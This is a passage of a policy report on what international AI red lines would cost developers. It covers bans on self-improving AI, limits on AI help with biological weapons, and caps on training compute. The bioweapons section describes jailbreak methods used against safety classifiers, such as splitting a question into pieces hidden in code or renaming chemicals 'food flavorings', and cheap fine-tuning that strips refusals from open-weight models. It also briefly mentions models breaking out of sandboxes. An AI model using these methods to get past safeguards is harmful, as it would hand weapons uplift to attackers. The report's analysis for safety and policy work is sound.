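The words "without explicit human authorization" further reduce what states would give up under the ban, and how much depends on what the words apply to. They could apply to building a model, so that nobody may build a self-improving system unless a person authorizes it. Since every company authorizes its own projects, the ban would then forbid nothing. More plausibly, they apply to the copying and improving. Companies would then have to prevent their models from doing either without permission, but could let them do both with it.

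A rule would be much stricter if it required human assistance as well as approval. The Beijing scientists' statement requires "explicit human approval and assistance", wording that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked some of their interviewees about in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Under that wording, a company could not hand the whole cycle of research to AI even if its chief executive approved.

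The Global Call's example also doesn't specify who must give the authorization or how much it covers. Anthropic's experience suggests that a person could not approve each step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. Software screened every decision in advance and blocked about 21,000. Spending ten seconds on each decision would have required more than 17,000 full-time human reviewers. A second system picks out about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

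Authorization would therefore have to cover whole projects. A manager could sign once and let agents improve a model for months, as long as they stayed within the project. OpenAI's plans would probably comply, because it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision and says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The clause thus protects against a model that acts on its own, but it doesn't stop a company from automating its research as fast as it can with proper authorization.

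Governments could close part of this gap by requiring an outside official to approve such work for a limited time and a stated amount of computing power. Developers would have to wait for permission and show regulators their most secret work, which would restore some of the burden that the clause had removed. OpenAI may be more open to this than most companies. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and says that whether to go ahead should depend partly on informed democratic choices.

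### Researchers disagree about a red line

The people who build these systems worry about automated research but disagree about banning it. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in a study and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The team recruited ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the rest through their papers and conference workshops.

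Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers worse by speeding up improvement in every capability. They disagreed about red lines, even though the interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments, which is milder than a prohibition. Even supporters of red lines saw practical problems with them.

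One problem was how to specify the red line. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger behind it. Anthropic's index shows how this could happen. A ban on letting AI lead more than half of a company's research would be precise, but the company could comply by counting tasks differently, and a small share of the work might matter more than all the rest. A scientist at a leading company also feared that the world might cross a threshold chosen today and find it "not that big of a deal".

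Others worried about verification and enforcement. One researcher called it "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following the rules, and some thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Even the tools that turn code into running programs can make AI faster, so it is hard to tell where self-improvement starts.

Inspectors may not see the most important systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A ban on self-improvement could therefore cost a company a great deal without reducing sales of any existing product, so forgone revenue is a poor measure of the ban's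 cost.

The last objection concerned timing and competition. A former employee of a leading company said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when needed. The interviews took place a year before OpenAI announced its research intern, so a line that seemed too early to some interviewees may not be too early now. Another former employee compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is easy for everyone to see.

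Five participants clearly preferred rules on transparency, often before the interviewers had raised the subject. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and to let outsiders see more of the models they used internally. Reporting burdens developers far less than a ban would, and some have begun doing it. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and OpenAI wants the law to require such tracking from every company, itself included. But governments would still need some way to stop the research if the reports revealed a serious danger.

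Field and colleagues did not choose a representative sample, and only one of them grouped the answers into themes. They had Claude sort the transcripts for some categories, including views on red lines. The study is more useful for understanding the objections than for estimating how common they are.

It also includes a comment from a professor at a Chinese university, who said that people in China mostly thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, was impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese companies were more interested in products that made money. If the government shared these views, it would have seen a ban on self-improvement as a small sacrifice, but also as nearly pointless.

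## Help with designing biological weapons

Nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, and no lawful business sells them. A ban on AI help with making them should therefore be one of the least burdensome items on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. That largely holds for a company that sells access to a general chatbot. The burden is greater for a company that wants drug researchers as customers, and the ban could stop developers from publishing the weights of capable models at all.

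### What the Biological Weapons Convention leaves out

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes. Each member must also prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and most have passed criminal laws to do this. Those laws apply to a user who makes such a weapon with a chatbot's help. They usually don't apply to the company that built the chatbot, because the convention covers germs, toxins and delivery equipment but not advice.

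A ban on AI help would require developers to make their models withhold it. Governments have hardly begun to impose such a duty. Only one of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted covers weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development, and it blocked them (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the company blocked them voluntarily, without legal guardrails. A less careful competitor could have kept the scientists as customers.

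The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office but no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have a verification body, which began listing possible misuses of AI in a report of March 2026, according to the Global Call's organizers. A duty on AI developers would be easier to check than the biological convention in one respect, because an inspector could test a commercial chatbot by sending it questions, without first having to find a secret laboratory.

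He could not do the same with a model that a government keeps for itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a state could sign the ban, enforce it against its own chatbot companies and still give its weapons scientists a model without safeguards. It would lose little strategic value by signing, so the ban would be easy to agree on but would mostly restrain private groups.

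The Global Call would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the two conventions. Only states can violate the conventions, so the first phrase matters more. "Facilitate" sets no minimum, so it covers any model that explains how viruses copy themselves, which helps weapons work a little, as a textbook does. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 chose a narrower standard, that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design such weapons. This is close to a limit on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available help. Developers' own rules mostly use uplift too.

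### How a developer complies

A developer first has to find out what its model knows. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three tests. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with textbook-style questions. Part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. Epoch considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it tests the practical know-how someone would need to produce an animal virus.

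The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a weak defense by itself. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against a model that had only its safety training. Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical agents. These classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a public contest that paid people to break the system, one universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many different questions, still worked.

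Attackers also found gaps that the contest had not closed. Some split a harmful question into pieces, hid them in a large body of computer code, and told the model to reassemble the question. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the question and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but required 50% more computing.

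Anthropic reduced the computing needed for screening by doing it in two stages. The first is a detector that uses very little computing and checks every conversation by reading the model's internal signals, which the model calculates anyway. It passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage usually adds a little computing instead of causing a customer to be refused. In 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

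Scientists with a good reason to ask dangerous questions need exemptions from the filters. Anthropic already granted some in 2025, after its staff manually checked that each user's organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its own information, according to the company's safeguards report.

### Cheaper filters with more to block

The published costs all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that safety is affordable.

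| Date | Safeguard | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First classifiers, prototype | High computing cost and many harmless requests refused |
| February 2025 | First classifiers, updated version | 23.7% more computing; refusals of harmless requests up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Early 2026 | Two-stage classifiers | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of harmless requests refused |
| June 2026 | Broad biology filter on Claude Fable 5 | Almost all biology questions blocked |
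| August 2026 | Narrower biology filter on Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks than before the update |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The prototype filter described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) was too expensive and too strict for ordinary use. Within about a year, the extra computing the filters needed fell from nearly 25% to about 1%, and wrongly refused requests fell from about one in 260 to one in 2,000. At that level, a rule requiring such filters would be a minor expense for a large developer.

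As models became better at biology, preventing misuse again became more burdensome, this time for people with harmless questions. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. It could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough, so it launched the model with a filter that blocked nearly everything in biology, including questions about laboratory results and symptoms. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Users whose questions are blocked get an answer from a less capable model instead.

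Two rounds of improvement removed most of these blocks. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as Fable 5 did after the August update, about 15 of every 100 biology requests blocked at launch were still blocked in August, and nine in November. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blocked requests include the questions that professional biologists are most likely to pay for.

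Monitoring is also a drawback for customers who want secrecy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of Mythos, the version with looser filters, must let the company keep their data for 30 days by default. A drug company may not want a copy of its research on someone else's servers. Anthropic is testing a system that would run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure.

### Drug research needs the same knowledge

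To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that checks only a user's questions can't always tell such work from an attempt to make a weapon, and a skilled attacker will pose as a vaccine researcher.

After the August update, Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, but admitted that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the model's launch drew a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it rerouted questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges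 that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects.

Developers can recover much of this income by selling to scientists they have checked. OpenAI launched a model for biology and drug discovery in April 2026 and has accepted applications from eligible organizations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos to approved biologists through its verification program. The two companies have also promised up to £200 million to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, on top of £100 million from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The laboratory is meant to speed up medical research as well as prevent misuse, so the companies expect to gain something from it.

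The remaining loss falls mostly on people who can't pass the checks. OpenAI's special access program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which leaves out researchers working alone. A small laboratory in a poor country may have as much expertise as a large company but find it harder to prove that its security is adequate.

Vetted access is also hard to reconcile with a red line. Mythos gives approved scientists help that its makers consider too dangerous for the public. Under a strict reading of "facilitate", deploying it at all would be illegal. Governments would have to exempt approved research and decide who may grant approval. At present that decision belongs to the company that sells access, which earns money from each approval.

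### Models that anyone can download

Filters, monitoring and vetting run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, and can also remove its refusals by training it further on examples of compliance. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The developer can't undo the release of a model's weights either. In 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some US organizations after the government approved. A government can cut off access to a model that runs on a company's servers, but not to one that thousands of people have already copied. If the copied model is capable of helping with a weapon, the developer has no reliable way to prevent that. A ban on deploying systems that facilitate such weapons, read literally, would then prohibit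 publishing the weights.

Companies that publish open models reply that the ban would forbid much more than it prevents. In a 2024 letter defending open release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a model's danger should be measured against what people can already find with a search engine. Open models also have benefits that a filtered service can't fully match. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can study how it works. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) listed such benefits and found that existing studies had mostly failed to measure how much risk open models add beyond that from the internet and other tools. Defenders add that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, for which a criminal still needs materials, equipment and practice.

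In 2025, OpenAI applied this reasoning to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before release, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. The copy was still weaker than OpenAI's best closed model of the time and only slightly better than open models already available, and OpenAI treated this as a reason to release gpt-oss.

Critics object to the comparison with what is already available. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could make a very dangerous model public without any single step looking dangerous. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models may be too risky to publish and that developers could provide many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers supervised access. The argument about laboratory work also weakens if models become good at coaching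 people through it. On the other hand, filtering a model does not fully contain its abilities. Anthropic says that competitors train their own models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, which can copy its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic claims that its newer techniques reduce the data these competitors collect by 90 to 99%.

Some developers try to avoid the choice by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the data for a fairly small model. The model resisted later attempts to teach it that knowledge much better than models protected by earlier methods, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and an agent with internet access could presumably find such information itself. Filtering also deprives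 honest virologists of the model's help with this material, because the developer can't exempt them.

Specialized biology models make the boundary harder to draw. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to design 16 working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Models of this kind, which read and write genetic sequences, can be small. Evo 2 is publicly available, but its training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A law written for chatbots could miss such a model, while a law covering every tool able to design a virus would also affect research on treating infections with bacteriophages.

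A ban on open release would burden some countries more than others. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose nothing and might gain customers. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so their government would have reason to see the ban as favoring the United States. One of these companies, Z.ai, has signed the Global Call, but not this ban.

### What the trials show about uplift

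How strict the ban should be depends partly on how much AI helps. The best direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

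In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. With so few successes, a simple calculation puts the effect of AI anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, AI users were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

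In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect for computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Both studies could be right, since a person may know what to do and still fail to do it in the lab.

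The laboratory trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better at biology and at long, complicated tasks. No published trial seems to have repeated it with them. It also tested only novices. The five cases that Anthropic reported in September involved scientists, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from a model's advice.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

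Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, before anyone had measured the effect in a laboratory. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was "not claiming affirmatively" that its new model was risky, but could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

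Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 when it could replace the rare experts whose absence limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, also places that model between the two thresholds. Opus 5 takes over when Fable 5 blocks a question about biology, so it needs safeguards too.

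Anthropic revised its definition of the second threshold in August (*Risk Report*, 2026). In September it again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold, "with some uncertainty".

The November tests of Mythos 5.2 show how much judgment is involved. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem involving bacteriophages, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the second threshold but complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would cross it.

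*Review of the CB risk determination* objected that the September judgment rested largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had let outsiders review a near-final model for other dangers but had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. That leaves the company to define the threshold, run the tests and decide the result, which probably no treaty partner would accept. Governments would also lack a ready replacement, since Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the best way to estimate such risks.

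*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against new weapons to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 although it judged that neither had crossed the second threshold, CB-2. A company can be this cautious because it can loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did in August. Governments deciding on open release would have to choose a threshold in advance, and that choice would largely determine how much they give up. A ban on publishing models above CB-1 might cover open models that are already as capable as the closed models of 2025. A ban set at CB-2 would not yet, by Anthropic's own judgment, stop anyone from publishing a model as capable as Mythos 5.2.

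## Caps on compute and capability, and what they would cost

A compute cap would stop developers from training large general-purpose models, whatever the intended use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would hold back development until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

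### What the draft treaty would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The rules for a training run would depend on how many FLOP it uses. The last column of the table gives the time each run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any cluster more powerful than that would have to be at a monitored site.

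| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it first and waits for approval | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

Without the last rule, owners could keep improving the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

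A developer whose training run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the coalition its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data center and approve the run in writing. The run could use only training methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

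All of this depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Slow cables between the chips would help prevent training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell whether chips were being used for training, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

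The limit is low by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 500 times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low training cost, used about four times the limit. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour and the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at the limit would cost about $700,000, and one the size of Grok 4's about $350 million. The cap would therefore restrict companies and universities much smaller than xAI.

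### Why the limit is on compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to cap compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A cap on capability therefore takes effect only once the model exists.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why that may be too late. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A government could order a company to delete a dangerous model, but could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

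Under a capability cap, a developer could also spend $350 million on a model and then learn that it is not allowed to sell it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes how the campaign group PauseAI tried to avoid this problem by including models that are *expected* to exceed GPT-4, a model from 2023, in its proposed restrictions. PauseAI notes that such a rule may be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict.

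Still, a capability cap has two advantages over a compute cap. It would leave alone a large model that can do nothing dangerous, and it would not weaken as training methods improve. If training becomes $g$ times as efficient each year, a run at the limit after $t$ years does the work of

$$10^{24} \times g^{t}$$

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of $g = 3$. At that rate, a developer could match Grok 4 without breaking the rule after about 5.7 years. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60, which would shorten that to about 18 months.

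Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate. At $g = 3$ it would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in a week. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters and eventually for home computers, a search the draft calls morally undesirable even if it were possible.

For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to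 do the restricted work.

The evidence supports the need for restrictions on algorithmic research, if not the claim that governments could easily enforce them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged past improvements in AI algorithms and examined which of them researchers could have developed with limited computing power. Either a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. A treaty that capped training runs but not research would therefore slow progress only for a while.

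### Money at stake and money lost

A cap would affect each part of the AI industry differently, so the industry's total size is a poor estimate of what a cap would cost, though people who call a cap unaffordable usually cite it. Some of the largest figures also measure spending, which is money that companies would keep if they didn't spend it.

Sales of existing models are the revenue most likely to survive a cap, because the draft treaty would let Anthropic and OpenAI go on selling them. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives the company's annualized revenue at the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gives a figure for OpenAI in late September. Both figures come from unnamed sources and project recent sales over a full year.

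A cap might even protect the owners of the best models already on the market. If nobody may train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP, newcomers cannot easily build a rival, and the owners no longer have to pay for the next generation. But those models would become outdated. Further training would be limited to about $70,000 per run at the prices used above, so a coding agent would gradually fall behind the software it works on unless its users supplied the missing information.

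This favorable estimate depends on existing models being safe to run. Barnett assumes they are, but he also counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and OpenAI had confined its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. A cautious government could decide that some models already in use meet Barnett's definition. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people do with the models as well as how companies train them. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would also end the revenue from existing models.

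The cap is designed to prevent growth from better models, and that growth is the hardest part to value. Nobody can cleanly separate sales that come from new abilities from sales that come from wider adoption of existing ones. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an investment manager's commentary, expects adoption and demand for computing to keep growing even if the leading companies slow down. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, argues that only a few businesses can yet fully use the most advanced models. If both are right, a cap would cost little at first and more each year, as customers caught up with what existing models can do.

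Investment in data centers is larger than the developers' revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg report, says the four are expected to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If a cap made them cancel a data center, they would lose the profit they expected from it and whatever they had already built or promised to pay for. The Bloomberg report puts the four companies' commitments for leases, energy and similar costs at almost $2.4 trillion, most of it for AI.

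Nvidia probably has the most to lose. NDTV gives estimates of $410 billion for its revenue and $239 billion for its net income in the fiscal year ending in January 2027. Customers would still need chips to run existing models, but the treaty would allow the coalition to limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, and it would ban research into more efficient designs. Customers with working chips would have much less reason to buy new ones that were no better. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes out of the same data-center budgets, so adding that revenue to those budgets would count some of the money twice.

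| Part of the industry | Money at stake | Under the draft treaty | Probable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Roughly $135 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, on uncertain reports | Sales may continue | Small, unless governments also restrict the use of these models |
| Better models | Unknown future sales | No new general-purpose models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Most of the growth that depends on new abilities |
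| Data centers | About $725 billion of planned investment in 2026 | Building may continue under inspection | Profits on canceled projects, and money already committed |
| AI chips | About $410 billion a year at Nvidia | Production tracked and perhaps limited, better designs banned | Potentially most of the growth in sales |

### What economists have estimated

Published estimates of what a treaty cap would cost are hard to find. The closest substitutes estimate the effect of a fall in AI investment for any reason. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics, a research firm, estimated that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $90 billion in a year. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely as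 long as demand for AI services holds up, partly because data centers take years to build and companies would probably finish those already started.

A sudden treaty would not allow such a gradual adjustment, so $90 billion may be too low. On the other hand, Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 anyway, and a loss that would have happened without a cap is not a cost of the cap. The firm also expects more of the damage to occur in Taiwan and Korea, which supply much of the equipment. Neither would initially have a seat on the treaty's governing council.

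Other economists disagree about how much the American economy depends on the boom. Bloomberg Economics attributes about half of the past year's growth to AI investment, NDTV reports. Barclays puts it at about a quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sky News Arabia. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, told the Journal that a complete halt to data-center construction and a 30% fall in share valuations would not by themselves cause a recession, because the United States imports so much of the equipment. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh was more pessimistic. He warned that lenders could lose up to $2 trillion, not counting losses on shares, if companies borrow as much as he expects and the boom collapses about two years later.

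Those losses on shares could be very large, because the S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion of market value since late 2022, most of it at companies tied to AI. But a share price is a forecast of profits, so counting both the lost profits and the fall in prices counts the same loss twice. Yglesias (2026) adds in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. An electrician who doesn't wire a data center can wire a hospital, and the country loses only the difference in value between the two jobs.

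The largest possible cost is the growth that better AI might have brought. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects forecasts that differ widely. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects only a modest gain, while the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year by 2030. Some of the gain Goldman estimated would survive a cap because businesses could still adopt existing models.

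A cap would prevent most of the gain Aschenbrenner predicts, and on his forecast it would be the most expensive policy in history. But a technology that could multiply the world's output that fast would also be unusually dangerous. Yglesias similarly argues that, for investors, people who fear AI and people who are wildly optimistic about it are forecasting the same thing, an extremely powerful technology. To be consistent, a government that uses the high forecast to estimate the cost of a cap must also use it, rather than a lower one, to estimate the danger.

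### When the cap ends

A temporary cap would cost less than its length suggests if computing power keeps growing while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops at date $z$ for a period $\delta$ while its computing power grows at rate $\gamma$. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause, a milestone due at $t_0$ arrives instead at $t_p$, where

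$$e^{\gamma t_p} = e^{\gamma t_0} + e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma \delta} - 1\right)$$

Suppose computing power doubles every year and a laboratory pauses for one year at the end of year 1. A model it would have finished at the end of year 3 then arrives only about four months late, because the laboratory resumes with twice the hardware it had when it stopped.

That catching up reduces the cost but may increase the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that computing power left unused during an agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ends. In the model, however, faster progress can also reduce the total risk, because a laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level of capability, and this can outweigh the risk added by waiting. That result depends on risk building up over time. If the main danger is that safety work can't keep up with a sudden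 jump, speed makes things worse. The draft treaty's power to limit chip production would keep the jump smaller, mostly at the chip makers' expense.

### Halting only the models that fail

The conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would use compute to decide which developers to inspect, not what to forbid. Developers above a threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

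Proposals for such thresholds span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some add higher tiers. For example, the campaigner Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 used about 20 times as much compute as that upper limit allows.

A developer that passed its audits would pay for the tests and face a delay before it could sell its model. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest that a developer that failed would have its training disrupted for weeks if the problem was fixable, and would lose the product if it wasn't. The conditional treaty would therefore be much cheaper than a fixed cap if most models passed.

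The conditional treaty's weak point is the audit, because tests can't yet certify that a system is safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Passing a test of dangerous skills also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, just as with tests of self-replication. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, would therefore design tests that could convince a skeptical politician, such as a trial of whether beginners can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Active Site ran a similar trial in early 2026, but the result was too uncertain to convince either side. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. That could turn the conditional treaty, like a behavior-based ban, into something close to a cap.

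On September 12, 2026, two months after the letter "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a slower pace without a treaty. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), its three steps were to place independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace across the industry, and have governments cooperate worldwide. None of these is a fixed limit on compute. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

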